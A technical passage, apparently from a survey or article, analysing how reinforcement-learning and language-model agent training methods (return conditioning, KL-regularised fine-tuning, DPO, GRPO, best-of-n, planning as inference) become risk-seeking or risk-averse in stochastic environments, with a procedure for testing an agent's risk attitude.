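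Yang and colleagues tested the method on the slot machines described above, and with 1,000 plays it came close to the best possible result. They also tested it on FrozenLake, a small grid on which the agent sometimes slips sideways. When the log came from a fairly good player, their method and Decision Transformer performed about equally well. When 70% of the logged moves were random, Decision Transformer was hardly better than copying the log, while their method still found reasonable policies.

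### Planners that count on favourable outcomes

Some methods generate possible futures and search them for a good plan. *Trajectory Transformer* (2021) predicts states, actions and rewards as one sequence and keeps the sequences with the highest predicted return. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how this search can fail when outcomes are random. In its example, one action gives a reward of 10 or −10 and another gives 6 or 4, each with equal probability. The search finds the sequence that ends in 10 and picks the first action, even though it averages 0 and the second averages 5.

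Their solution is to train one model of the agent's behaviour and another of the environment. Each model has at most 16 codes, which stand for different ways of driving in the first model and different reactions from traffic in the second. The planner tries every combination and picks the way of driving whose worst outcome is best.

This replaces accidental risk-seeking with extreme risk aversion. The example gamble would be worth 0, because losing is its worst outcome. The rule ignores probabilities, so a car might never drive off if its environment model could generate a pedestrian stepping out at any moment. The rule works only if the model leaves out very unlikely events.

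Villaflor and colleagues tested the planner in a simulation in which the car ahead brakes hard half the time and otherwise speeds away:

| Method | Average return | Episodes without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models, worst case | 78.5 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, highest return in the log | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, average return of the best logged driver | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned target | 73.4 | 100% |
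| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 92% |

With the highest return as its target, Decision Transformer crashed every time the other car braked. With a lower target, it was safe but failed to take advantage of a clear road.

The results were closer in a realistic driving simulator. In a town absent from the log, the worst-case planner completed 96.3% of its routes, and Decision Transformer with a tuned target completed 96.0%. Implicit Q-learning, a value-based method, completed 99.0%. Villaflor and colleagues see their work as compatible with value learning, but these results suggest a designer who can learn accurate value estimates may not need the separate models.

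*Diffusion planners* can have the same fault. A diffusion model generates a sample by removing noise from random numbers in many small steps, and these planners use one to generate states and actions together. The designer supplies a target return, or steers each denoising step towards a higher predicted return. If the steering weights trajectories exactly by the exponential of their return, the plans come from the trajectory posterior, which overstates the chance of winning. Planning again after every action lets the agent respond to bad luck, but only after it has placed the bet. To avoid the fault, a designer can steer only the actions, generate the outcomes with an unsteered model, and average the return over many of them.

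*Optimistic World Models* (2026) makes the environment model optimistic to encourage exploration. An extra training term raises the probability of simulated transitions that lead to better results than expected. If we give this term a tenth of the weight of the ordinary fit to the data and ignore a further entropy bonus, the model's winning probability for the example gamble rises from 0.2 to 0.28. The gamble's estimated value is then 1.12, which is higher than the safe action's. As with K-learning, the optimism helps only while the agent is still learning the odds, so the term's weight must shrink as data accumulates.

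### Repeating the process with new data

Agents that can act in the environment often alternate between collecting episodes and retraining. They treat each episode as an example of how to reach the goal it reached, even if they were aiming for a different one. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) show in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* that this procedure does not always approach the best policy.

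In their example, two goals are equally common, and each of two actions reaches its own goal with probability 0.6 and the other goal with probability 0.4. The best policy always takes the matching action and succeeds 60% of the time. Across both goals, the log contains each action equally often. Among episodes that reached a given goal, 60% used the matching action, so the retrained agent uses it 60% of the time and succeeds in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of episodes. The next log again contains both actions equally often, so further retraining leaves the success rate at 52%. Even an agent that starts with the best policy falls to 52% after one round of retraining.

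Repeated conditioning can improve the policy when each round starts from the previous round's policy. Here, mixing episodes from both goals cancels the improvement. If the agent learned each goal only from episodes in which it pursued that goal, the probability of the matching action would rise from 0.5 to 0.60, 0.69 and 0.77 over the first three rounds, and approach 1 with further rounds.

*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) similarly concludes that imitating episodes after relabelling them with their outcomes, as these methods do, doesn't necessarily improve the policy. But a simple modification guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

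### Choosing what to learn from a log

**Condition on the return** if the environment is almost deterministic, the log contains many complete episodes with the desired return, and the designer knows which return to ask for. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the achieved return falls short of the target by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where H is the number of steps, α is the probability that a logged episode reaches the target, and ε is the largest probability that a step departs from its usual outcome. With 10 steps, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 1.2. With ε = 0.01 the limit is 12, which is more than the highest possible return, so the guarantee is useless.

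Before training, a designer can check whether reaching a target return depended on luck. For each state and action, each next state should be about as frequent in episodes that reached the target as in the whole log. In the example gamble, the agent wins 20% of all gambles but 100% of those with a return of 4, so a target of 4 fails the check.

**Conditioning on the expected return** is suitable when outcomes are random but the log contains complete examples of good behaviour, with enough repetition to average out the luck. It also suits a designer who wants to choose between several levels of performance.

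Value learning is a better choice than return conditioning when the log contains only parts of a good solution. Suppose two logged episodes pass through the same middle state, and one earns 1 before it and 0 after, while the other earns 0 before it and 1 after. Value learning can combine the good halves into a return of 2. Return conditioning has no episode with a return of 2 to learn from, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't solve this problem either.

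The gap can be very large even without randomness. In one deterministic example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, good play so rarely follows the better first move in the log that conditioning on most target returns favours the worse one. With 20 steps, a target return that favours the better move occurs in fewer than one in ten billion logged episodes, whereas value learning needs only examples of the individual steps.

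In the benchmark tests, value-based methods outperformed return conditioning on most datasets, especially in mazes where the agent had to combine parts of different routes. Return conditioning did well on a robot-hand task with only 25 human demonstrations, where one of the two value-based methods was highly unstable. Value learning is therefore the better default for a random environment with a large and varied log. Conditioning on expected return is worth trying when the log is small but contains good complete episodes.

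## Training language-model agents in unpredictable environments

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. This transition is deterministic, so any uncertainty about how a response will turn out comes from the model's own choices, which training can change. When the model calls tools, browses the web or talks to users, the outputs and replies it receives also become part of the text, and training can't change how the environment produces them.

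### Plain text as Bayesian inference

Fine-tuning usually maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the model before fine-tuning. A designer can treat the whole response as one action or each token as a separate one. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that the two views are equivalent without discounting, because the divergence between two distributions over responses equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token.

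Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy for this objective gives each response x the probability

π*(x) ∝ π_ref(x) × exp(reward(x)/β)

This has the same form as the trajectory posterior, with the original model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, so the model would lose its variety. The penalty makes the target a full distribution, which Korbak and colleagues credit with keeping the model's output fluent and diverse.

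When a model only writes text, it can reproduce this posterior. Suppose it writes a safe answer worth 1 half the time and otherwise attempts a hard proof, which is worth 4 if correct and succeeds one time in five. As with the example gamble, under the posterior at β = 1 the model attempts the proof 81% of the time and succeeds in 93% of attempts, for an average reward of 3.2. Training can in principle achieve this, because whether a proof is correct depends only on its tokens.

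Suppose the agent instead queries an unreliable database, which returns the needed record one time in five. The posterior is the same, but the database still fails four times in five after training, so copying the posterior's choices lowers the agent's average return.

### When tools respond at random

An agent that maximises the penalised objective is still risk-neutral when tools are random, but the formula for its best policy no longer holds. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) gives a minimal counterexample in which the agent has only one action and a fair coin flip then sets the reward to 0 or 1. Every policy is worth 0.5, but the formula gives 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.93 at β = 0.1 because it shifts the odds of the coin.

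Methods that directly target the posterior share this optimism. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for models that developers can use but not retrain. The method runs several copies of an agent in parallel, scores their progress with a separately trained value function, and at chosen steps drops low-scoring copies and duplicates high-scoring ones. With enough copies, the remaining ones approximate samples from the posterior. The derivation treats the tools' responses as part of the policy, although Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that tools may be random. By Zhang's argument, the posterior then includes luck that the agent can't reproduce.

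Whether this does harm depends on what happens to the discarded copies. In a simulated environment, the operator can keep the luckiest copy. If eight copies all take the example gamble, at least one wins with probability 0.83, so the best result averages 3.3. Hwang and colleagues test their method on simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks, where it beats prompting alone. With enough copies, it also beats GRPO, a standard training method that compares several responses to the same prompt. But if the agent spends real money, the operator must also pay for the seven discarded attempts.

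Hard constraints also weaken in unpredictable environments. Korbak and colleagues describe a dialogue system that must never curse, and define its target distribution by removing every response that contains a curse and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Suppose a browsing agent must keep curses out of its transcripts, and it initially divides its visits equally between a clean site and one where half the pages contain curses. Removing the transcripts with curses leaves a set in which one visit in three is to the second site. An agent trained to visit the second site that often still meets a curse in one visit out of six, because half of that site's pages contain them.

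Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning isn't a good formal framework for fine-tuning language models, partly because it treats the model as a policy even though plain text has no useful notion of state. Their case is much weaker for an agent with tools, because the agent needs to distinguish its own choices from the environment's responses, and reinforcement learning already makes that distinction.

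Zhang's solution is to set a target for each token instead of for whole responses. A token's probability rises or falls with its *advantage*, which is the expected return after that token minus the expected return before it, under the tools' true probabilities. In the example gamble, if the agent starts out equally likely to gamble or play safe, the gamble's advantage is −0.1 and the safe action's is +0.1. At β = 1, one update correctly lowers the probability of gambling from 0.5 to 0.45. Zhang proves that an episode's final return can replace the expected return, because random tool outputs add noise to the updates without changing their average. Zhang leaves large-scale tests to later work.

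### How much training can change a trajectory's probability

Liu shows that randomness also removes a useful limit on how far the best policy can move from the reference. The earlier decomposition of a trajectory's return gives

β log(probability under π* / probability under π_ref) = return − luck − V(s₁)

In a deterministic environment with a fixed length, luck is zero. If there are H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the return is at most H and the starting value V(s₁) is at least 0, so no trajectory can become more than exp(H/β) times as likely. Liu credits this result to Foster and colleagues. When the only reward is a final 0 or 1, the limit is exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1.

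In a random environment, bad luck makes the luck term negative, and subtracting it raises the ratio. Suppose a tool call works half the time, and a successful call gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. After each failure, the agent can try again or give up with a reward of 0. The reference policy tries with probability 0.5, and at β = 1 the best policy tries with probability 0.67. A run of ten failed calls is then about 19 times as likely under the best policy, although no episode can return more than 1. This large ratio doesn't indicate a fault, because the next call is still as likely to work as the first.

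Liu replaces the limit with a power law. If an event has probability p under the best policy, its probability under the reference is at least

e^(−2.75 H/β) × p^(1 + 6H/β)

where H is now the average episode length implied by the discount factor. The guarantees differ greatly for an event that the best policy produces 1% of the time:

| H/β | Lowest reference probability, deterministic and fixed length | Lowest reference probability, random |
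|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.000000003 |
| 1 | 0.004 | less than 10⁻¹⁵ |

These are guaranteed minimums, and the actual probabilities may be much higher. But Liu also constructs chains of risky choices, similar to the failing tool, for which some power law is unavoidable when β is at least H. An episode that ends at a random time can also break the original limit, even without random tools.

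### Learning from the reference policy's episodes

The limit matters when the training data come from the reference policy. In a deterministic environment with exp(H/β) = 10, anything that the best policy does in 10% of its episodes appears in at least 1% of the reference policy's episodes. When tools respond randomly, the training data may contain almost no examples of the long recoveries from failure that the best agent would attempt.

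Liu shows that learning is still possible without assuming that the log covers these cases. If β is at least 1.4H, the amount of data needed grows no faster than a power of 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated shortfall in the penalised objective. At β = 1.4H, Liu's method needs at most about 39 times as much data to halve the shortfall, ignoring logarithmic factors. The lower bound grows only slightly more than twofold, so the increase actually needed could be far smaller. This range of β covers only mild fine-tuning, in which the best policy picks any token at most about twice as often as the reference does.

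Behaviour that the reference model almost never shows is hard to learn, even in plain text generation. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) describes a lower bound by Foster and colleagues on the number of samples that training needs. The bound grows with the smaller of exp(highest reward/β) and the largest factor by which the best policy raises a response's probability over the reference model. Training therefore needs many samples when the reference model rarely produces good responses and β is small.

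Random tool outcomes can also mislead an agent that learns from a log, as Liu demonstrates with a choice between one common action and many rare ones. Suppose a log contains 1,000 tool calls. Half go to a reliable tool that works 75% of the time, and the rest go to 500 other tools, one call each, that all work 50% of the time. About 250 of these tools will succeed on their single call, so a learner that relies on the observed averages will estimate their success rate as 100%. At β = 0.05, it gives them 99% of its calls, and its success rate falls from the log's 62.5% to about 50%.

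This learner has a risk-neutral objective, but it overestimates tools that succeeded by luck. If the tools were deterministic, one success would show that a tool works. Liu's pessimistic method subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of any action with few samples, and its guarantee still holds in problems of this kind.

### Preferences between trajectories

Many developers train models on people's choices between two responses instead of on numerical rewards. *Direct preference optimisation* uses these choices without training a separate reward model. It treats β log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) as the implicit reward of response x, and adjusts the model until differences in this reward predict which responses people prefer.

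This works for plain text because luck is zero. Summing the per-token terms cancels the intermediate values and leaves the return minus the value of the prompt. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the prompt's value cancels in the comparison.

When tools reply randomly, one term in the sum adds the average value of the possible replies, and the next subtracts the value of the reply that actually arrived. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li et al., 2026) shows that these terms no longer cancel, so the return can't be calculated from the probabilities alone. The remainder is due to luck and generally differs between the two trajectories.

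If a designer ignores this, it changes how often the agent takes the example gamble. In the usual model of preferences, people prefer one episode to another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first episode's return minus the second's. Under this model, they prefer a win to the safe episode 95% of the time, and a loss to the safe episode 27% of the time. Since the gamble wins one time in five, they prefer it in 41% of comparisons overall. At β = 1, direct preference optimisation therefore produces an agent that gambles with probability 0.41 instead of 0.45.

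That error is small, but it becomes enormous if losing pays −100:

| Payoff for losing | Gambling, if people judge outcomes | Gambling, if people judge decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| −100 | 0.19 | about 10⁻³⁵ |

A disastrous outcome can only lose a comparison, so the data barely reflect how bad it was. The method is risk-averse on the original gamble, with a certainty equivalent of 0.62. With the large loss, the certainty equivalent is −0.45, far above the mean of −79.2, so the same method is extremely risk-seeking.

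The right-hand column assumes that people compare the expected returns of the two choices and ignore which outcome happened to follow. Knox and colleagues proposed a model of this kind in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), in which preferences depend on *regret*, meaning how far a person's or agent's decisions fell short of the best available ones. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), argues that regret describes human preferences better than total reward does. It illustrates this with two pieces of behaviour that collect the same reward, although one involves better decisions.

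The two models agree when transitions are deterministic and both episodes start in the same state and run to the end. Complete text responses to one prompt meet these conditions, so the choice of model matters mainly for agents. The human preferences in the 2022 study came from a deterministic task, so they can't show whether people would excuse a good decision that turned out badly. A designer shouldn't assume that people would. It would be safer to show annotators the situation at the time of the decision and hide the outcome.

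Oh and colleagues prove that, even when tools behave randomly, the implicit reward of the best policy, β log(π*/π_ref), still equals the advantage of each action. They call this the *progress advantage*, and it can score an agent's individual steps without further training. In the example, every gamble scores −0.10 at β = 1, whether it wins or loses. This helps identify the step at which an agent made a mistake, because bad luck after an action doesn't lower that action's score.

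They report that the score picks the best of eight attempts more reliably than the model's own confidence or dedicated reward models. These results concern evaluation after training, so they don't show that preference training works with random tools. The proof also assumes that the agent has fully optimised the penalised objective, which real agents only do approximately. In practice, the reference model must be similar enough to the trained model for the difference between them to reflect the task, but not so similar that little difference remains.

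### Fine-tuning on successful episodes

A simpler method is to run the agent many times, keep the successful episodes and train the model to imitate them. If success is binary and is all the designer cares about, this is conditioning with the right utility. Tools that behave randomly then cause no unwanted risk attitude, and repeating the process favours the actions that succeed most often.

With graded scores, however, fine-tuning an agent on only its top-scoring episodes can lower its average score. Suppose a coding agent can either make a careful edit, which always scores 7, or rewrite the whole program. A rewrite depends on an unpredictable external service, so it scores 10 with probability 0.3 and 2 otherwise, for a mean of 4.4. In 1,000 episodes split evenly between the two, 150 score 10. If the designer keeps only the top 15%, every training example is a successful rewrite. The fine-tuned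 agent then always rewrites, and its average score drops from 5.7 to 4.4.

Keeping every episode that scores at least 7 gives a better result, with rewrites in 23% of the examples and an average score of 6.4 after training. But the share would still be 23% if a successful rewrite scored 100, because a cut-off ignores how far a score is above it. The agent would then be too cautious about large gains.

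Another common choice is to keep the best of n attempts at each task:

| Attempts per task | Share of rewrites among the kept episodes | Average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.7 |
| 2 | 40% | 6.0 |
| 4 | 49% | 5.7 |
| 8 | 73% | 5.1 |
| 16 | 93% | 4.6 |

A second attempt helps a little, but further attempts make the training examples look better and the agent perform worse. The good rewrites differ from the bad ones only in what the external service did. If the task involved only text, they would differ in their tokens, and imitating the good ones could teach the model to write good rewrites. An inconsistent grader causes the same problem if it sometimes gives unconventional answers a 10 and sometimes a 2.

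### Curves over prompts and curves over episodes

Training for mathematical reasoning often uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that with this reward, several popular algorithms in effect maximise an increasing function of p, the probability of answering a given prompt correctly. These functions can look like the utility functions that determine risk attitudes, but they apply to p rather than to the reward.

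*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) gives GRPO's score for a response as the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In a large group, the standard deviation of a 0/1 reward is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a response earns a reward of 1. The average update is therefore ∇p / √(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p.

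Other training procedures correspond to other functions of p. Training on every correct response follows the gradient of p at first, while training on one correct response per prompt follows the gradient of ln p. Some designers aim to maximise *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for independent attempts.

The curves disagree about which prompts to improve. Suppose one update would raise the success rate on a medium prompt from 0.50 to 0.58, and another would raise it on a hard prompt from 0.05 to 0.10:

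| Curve | Gain from the medium prompt | Gain from the hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 2 arcsin √p (GRPO) | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| ln p | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| pass@8 | 0.003 | 0.23 |

Only the first curve favours the medium prompt. But for any single prompt, all four curves favour whatever makes a correct answer more likely, so none introduces a preference for or against luck. A utility function over episode returns would have no effect here, because with only two possible returns its average is a linear function of p.

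The separation fails if all attempts at a prompt share the same random conditions. Suppose a website is down half the time. One method succeeds with probability 0.9 when the site is up and 0.1 when it is down, for an average of 0.5. Another always succeeds with probability 0.45. If the site's status is drawn separately for each attempt, every curve ranks the first method higher. If all attempts in a group share one status, the logarithmic curve gives the first method the average of ln 0.9 and ln 0.1, which is −1.20, and the second method −0.80. It now ranks the second method higher despite its lower average success rate, because the curve is applied to each state of the website separately and so acts as a risk-averse utility. Pass@8 also ranks the second method higher, but this is the right ranking if the user really gets eight attempts, since at least one succeeds 99% of the time, compared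 with 78% for the first method.

With graded returns, training for the best of k attempts is risk-seeking. The better of two plays of the example gamble returns 1.44 on average, so an agent trained for the best of two prefers the gamble to the safe return of 1. This preference is correct when the user can discard the worse attempt, but not when the agent will act only once.

GRPO's treatment of graded returns depends on the size of the group. In a very large group, GRPO subtracts the same average from every return and divides by the same standard deviation, so the update for each prompt follows the mean return and is risk-neutral. In a group of two, the better response always scores +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their returns are, so the agent learns to prefer whichever option wins most comparisons. If the gamble paid 10 instead of 4, its mean would be 2, twice the safe payment,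 but it would still lose four comparisons out of five and training would discourage it. If the agent starts out choosing the two options equally often, groups of eight also push it away from this better option on average, because 43% of them contain no winning gamble. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average update follows the mean return at any group size, but prompts with large payoffs have more influence on training.

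## Testing the risk attitude of a trained agent

A designer can infer an agent's risk attitude from its objective only if the objective is known and training has nearly optimised it. Often neither is true of a finished agent, and the evidence has to come from its choices. A single choice is weak evidence because several different faults can lead to the same gamble. A test should therefore change one feature of the gamble at a time.

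### The test procedure

1. Offer the example gamble against sure payoffs between 0 and 4, many times each and in random order. The sure payoff at which the agent gambles half the time is its *switch point*.
2. Divide all the payoffs by ten and find the switch point again.
3. Replace the gamble with a sure payment of 0.8, its mean, and find the switch point again.
4. Retrain the agent, or have it plan again, at half the temperature.
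5. Compare how often the agent's model predicts a win with how often the gamble wins.

The agent must not learn during the test, because otherwise the outcomes would change its behaviour. A robot can't read a description of a gamble, so the tester has to build the gamble from situations whose odds the robot has already learned.

If nothing else is wrong, the switch point is the certainty equivalent. Leftover randomness in the agent's choices makes the change from gambling to playing safe more gradual, but doesn't move the switch point. Here are the results for seven hypothetical agents that start at temperature 1:

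| Agent | Original gamble | Payoffs divided by 10 | Sure 0.8 replaces the gamble | Temperature 0.5 | Predicted chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, dynamics held fixed | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Conditions on success | 2.46 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 3.20 | 0.20 |
| Squares the return | 1.79 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 1.79 | 0.20 |
| Risk-neutral, overestimates the odds | 1.80 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 0.45 |
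| Gets a bonus for unpredictable outcomes | 1.30 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.20 |
| Gets a bonus of 1 for unfamiliar options | 1.80 | 1.08 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| Has a reference policy that gambles 80% of the time | 2.19 | 1.47 | 2.19 | 1.49 | 0.20 |

Six of the seven look risk-seeking in the first column, but only some of them are.

Dividing all the payoffs by ten shows whether an agent's risk attitude depends on the size of the stakes, as it does with exponential utility. It also reveals any bonuses that don't shrink with the payoffs. The test can't distinguish an agent that squares its returns from one that overestimates its luck, because for both agents the payoff at which they switch between the safe and risky options falls by exactly a factor of ten.

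The sure payment of 0.8 shows whether randomness matters to the agent. If the switch point stays high, the cause is either a habit or an exploration bonus. Letting the agent try the option many times distinguishes the two, because an exploration bonus should fade with experience. In a longer task, a random outcome may be worth more to an agent that can react to it, so the sure payment must equal the mean return including those reactions.

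Step 4 concerns the temperature used in training or planning. Changing it helps identify an agent that conditions on success, because such an agent becomes more optimistic as the temperature falls. Changing the sampling temperature of a finished policy only makes its choices more or less random, which is useful for detecting leftover action randomness.

Step 5 distinguishes the agent that squares its returns from the one with the wrong odds. Twenty plays are usually enough to detect an error this large, because the observed frequency then has a standard error of 0.09 and the two predictions differ by 0.25. But the agent that conditions on success passes this check, because its model contains the true odds and it becomes optimistic when it plans. If it generates whole trajectories, the tester should also count the wins in those, where they would make up 93% of the imagined gambles.

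A policy without an explicit model has no predictions to compare. With a language model, a tester can ask about the odds before asking for a decision. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) similarly separates the steps from observations to factual belief, then to belief about the context, and finally to the risky decision. Its tasks include steering a drone and allocating care to patients. If an agent takes a target return as input, a tester can also compare that target with the return the agent achieves.

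### How many episodes the test needs

The example gamble has a variance of 2.56 and so a standard deviation of 1.6. The standard error of its average payoff over n plays is 1.6/√n, and getting this down to 0.05 requires

n = (1.6/0.05)² = 1,024

That is 1,024 gambles, not 1,024 episodes. An agent that gambles 45% of the time needs about 2,300 episodes to produce them.

An agent's choices are much more informative about its risk attitude than its returns are. At temperature 1, the agent that conditions on success has an average return of 0.84, and the risk-neutral agent has an average return of 0.91. A tester would need about 5,600 episodes from each agent to separate these averages by three standard errors. The agents gamble with probabilities 0.81 and 0.45 respectively, and a tester could easily distinguish these with 50 choices from each.

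The number of choices needed to locate a switch point depends on how randomly the agent chooses. If all the offers are close to the switch point, the standard error is about 2 × temperature/√n. Reaching a standard error of 0.05 then takes 1,600 choices at temperature 1 but only 16 at temperature 0.1.

Rare disasters are the exception, because a modest sample doesn't measure them well. An outcome with a probability of one in a thousand has a 36% chance of never occurring in 1,024 plays. For such outcomes, the tester should calculate the mean from known odds, or make the disaster more frequent in a simulation and tell the agent about the change.

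### Why nearly deterministic benchmarks hide the fault

*Normalised entropy* measures how random an environment is. It is the average entropy of the next state divided by its largest possible value, so it runs from 0 when the environment is deterministic to 1 when every next state is equally likely. The example gamble has a normalised entropy of 0.72.

Suppose the gamble instead pays 4 in 199 cases out of 200. Its normalised entropy is 0.045 and its mean is 3.98. An agent that conditions on success values it at 3.995, which is 0.015 too high. The 1,024 plays above would be far too few to detect this error. Most differences between methods on such a task will have other causes, such as how well each method searches.

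The fault can still do harm when entropy is low. Suppose an action pays 1.1 in 199 cases out of 200 and −100 in the remaining one. Its mean is 0.59, but an agent that conditions on success values it at 1.095 and so prefers it to a sure 1. The average entropy can also be low when a few transitions are very random. If one transition in twenty is as random as the example gamble and the others are deterministic, the normalised entropy is only 0.036.

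### Which type of inference is planning

*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) gives the most systematic comparison across levels of randomness. It shows that the several different calculations researchers call "planning as inference" differ only in how they count entropy.

Each calculation searches over distributions of states and actions. The score of a distribution is

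(1/λ) × (expected log-probability of its transitions under the true dynamics + λ × expected return + entropy term)

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The entropy terms below are summed over time steps, and every type except MAP also includes the entropy of the starting state. The last column gives the best score for the choice between the example gamble and the safe payment at λ = 1.

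| Type of inference | Entropy counted at each step | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | H(s′ given s, a) + H(a given s) | 2.67 |
| Exact planning | H(s′ given s, a) | 2.46 |
| Marginal MAP | H(s′ given s, a) + H(a given s) − H(a) | 2.46 |
| MAP | none | 2.39 |
| Marginal, uniform prior over actions | H(s′ given s, a) + H(a given s) − log of the number of actions | 1.98 |

*Marginal* inference sums over all trajectories. *MAP* (maximum a posteriori) inference picks the single best trajectory. *Marginal MAP* picks the best fixed sequence of actions while averaging over what the environment does. Exact planning gives the next state's entropy a weight of 1 and the action's entropy a weight of 0.

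"Exact" here refers to exponential utility, with λ corresponding to κ. At λ = 1, an exact planner therefore still prefers the example gamble. The next state's entropy and the transition log-probability combine into a KL penalty for changing the transition probabilities, which becomes prohibitive as λ approaches zero. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that in this limit the problem is the standard linear programme for maximising average return.

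MAP has no such sensible limit in a random environment, because each unlikely event reduces its score by −log(probability)/λ whether or not the event matters. If the gamble won half the time, its mean would be 2, but its MAP score would be 3.31 with λ = 1 and −2.9 with λ = 0.1. An agent using MAP would therefore take the gamble in the first case and refuse it in the second.

MAP, marginal MAP and exact planning all give the same answer when the dynamics are deterministic. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that, with random dynamics, marginal MAP comes at least as close to the exact planning value as MAP or marginal inference with a uniform prior. The remaining error in marginal MAP comes from committing to a sequence of actions in advance.

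A small task shows the effect of that commitment. An agent has seven time steps and must be at a goal location at the end. It can jump to any location, but the right jump depends on where it is standing. It can also turn down a knob so that every action leads to the goal, but this reduces the final reward from 1 to 0.33. A planner that expects to react leaves the knob alone and gets 1. A marginal MAP planner turns the knob all the way down and gets 0.33, even though it replans at every step. A perfect MAP planner averages about 0.13.

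The marginal MAP planner gives up most of the reward for certainty because its plan doesn't account for the fact that it will see where it is before it acts. An observer would probably call it risk-averse, although it has no aversion to chance as such. The single-choice gamble in step 1 avoids this confusion because the agent has no decisions left to make after the outcome.

A related fault makes agents look risk-seeking. *Determinisation in hindsight* samples the environment's random outcomes in advance, finds the best plan for each sample and averages the results. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues use the fact that this overestimates what a real agent can achieve, because each plan relies on outcomes the agent won't know in time. Suppose an agent can take a sure 1.2 or enter a room that offers the usual choice between 1 and the example gamble. In hindsight it would gamble only when it was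 going to win, so the room seems to be worth 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. The agent therefore gives up the 1.2 and enters the room, where it can average at most 1. Its predicted odds are correct, so step 5 wouldn't detect the fault.

### Experiments with increasing randomness

Real planning problems often have *factored* states, made up of many variables, such as the status of each computer in a network. Such problems have too many possible states for exact planning. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues propose *value belief propagation*, which approximates the exact planning score by passing messages between neighbouring variables.

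The first test of value belief propagation used 5,000 randomly generated problems with normalised entropies across the range. Each had two actions, four time steps and a single reward of 1 at the end, and was small enough to solve exactly for comparison. When randomness was low, exact MAP and exact marginal MAP beat value belief propagation. When randomness was high, value belief propagation beat all the other types of inference, both at estimating the value of a problem and at choosing the next action. Its approximate solution to the right objective did better than even exact solutions to the wrong one.

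The next experiments used six domains from a 2011 planning competition, with ten problems per domain, 40 steps per episode and 30 simulations per problem. In the four domains with normalised entropies below 0.05, value belief propagation was competitive with the best existing planners. In the other two, Game of Life (0.18) and SysAdmin (0.23), it clearly outperformed SOGBOFA-LC, a planner based on marginal MAP whose earlier version came second in the 2018 competition. Even SysAdmin is much less random than the synthetic problems on which value belief propagation dominated.

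These experiments support the claim that the methods differ when the environment is random, but they don't measure risk attitude. With a final reward of 0 or 1, the shape of the utility function makes no difference. In the competition tasks, the new method ran with λ close to zero. The gains therefore come from anticipating reactions and from better approximations.

In *Approximate Inference for Stochastic Planning in Factored Spaces*, Wu and Khardon (2022) had already run other methods on the same six domains. They distinguish *backward* inference, which assumes success and infers the actions, from *forward* inference, which searches for actions that make success likely. In their main construction, the chance of success is proportional to the total reward, so exact inference would be risk-neutral. They combined each direction with two approximations, belief propagation and *mean field*,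 which treats all variables as independent.

Over 12 simulations per problem, forward belief propagation beat backward belief propagation, and it beat mean field in all the domains. For mean field, the direction made no significant difference. Mean field improved in two domains when Wu and Khardon held its belief about every state variable at 0.5 instead of updating it. They attribute mean field's failures to its many variables and its sensitivity to the order of updates. Their own method, which averages over the states and approximates only the actions, performed about as well as forward belief propagation.

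In one comparison, switching mean field to exponentiated rewards, which are risk-seeking in a random environment, raised its score in two domains. A designer who chose between the versions on those scores could pick the risk-seeking one without noticing, because the approximation has a large effect on the score and most of these domains have too little randomness for optimism to lower it much.

### Stated choices of language models

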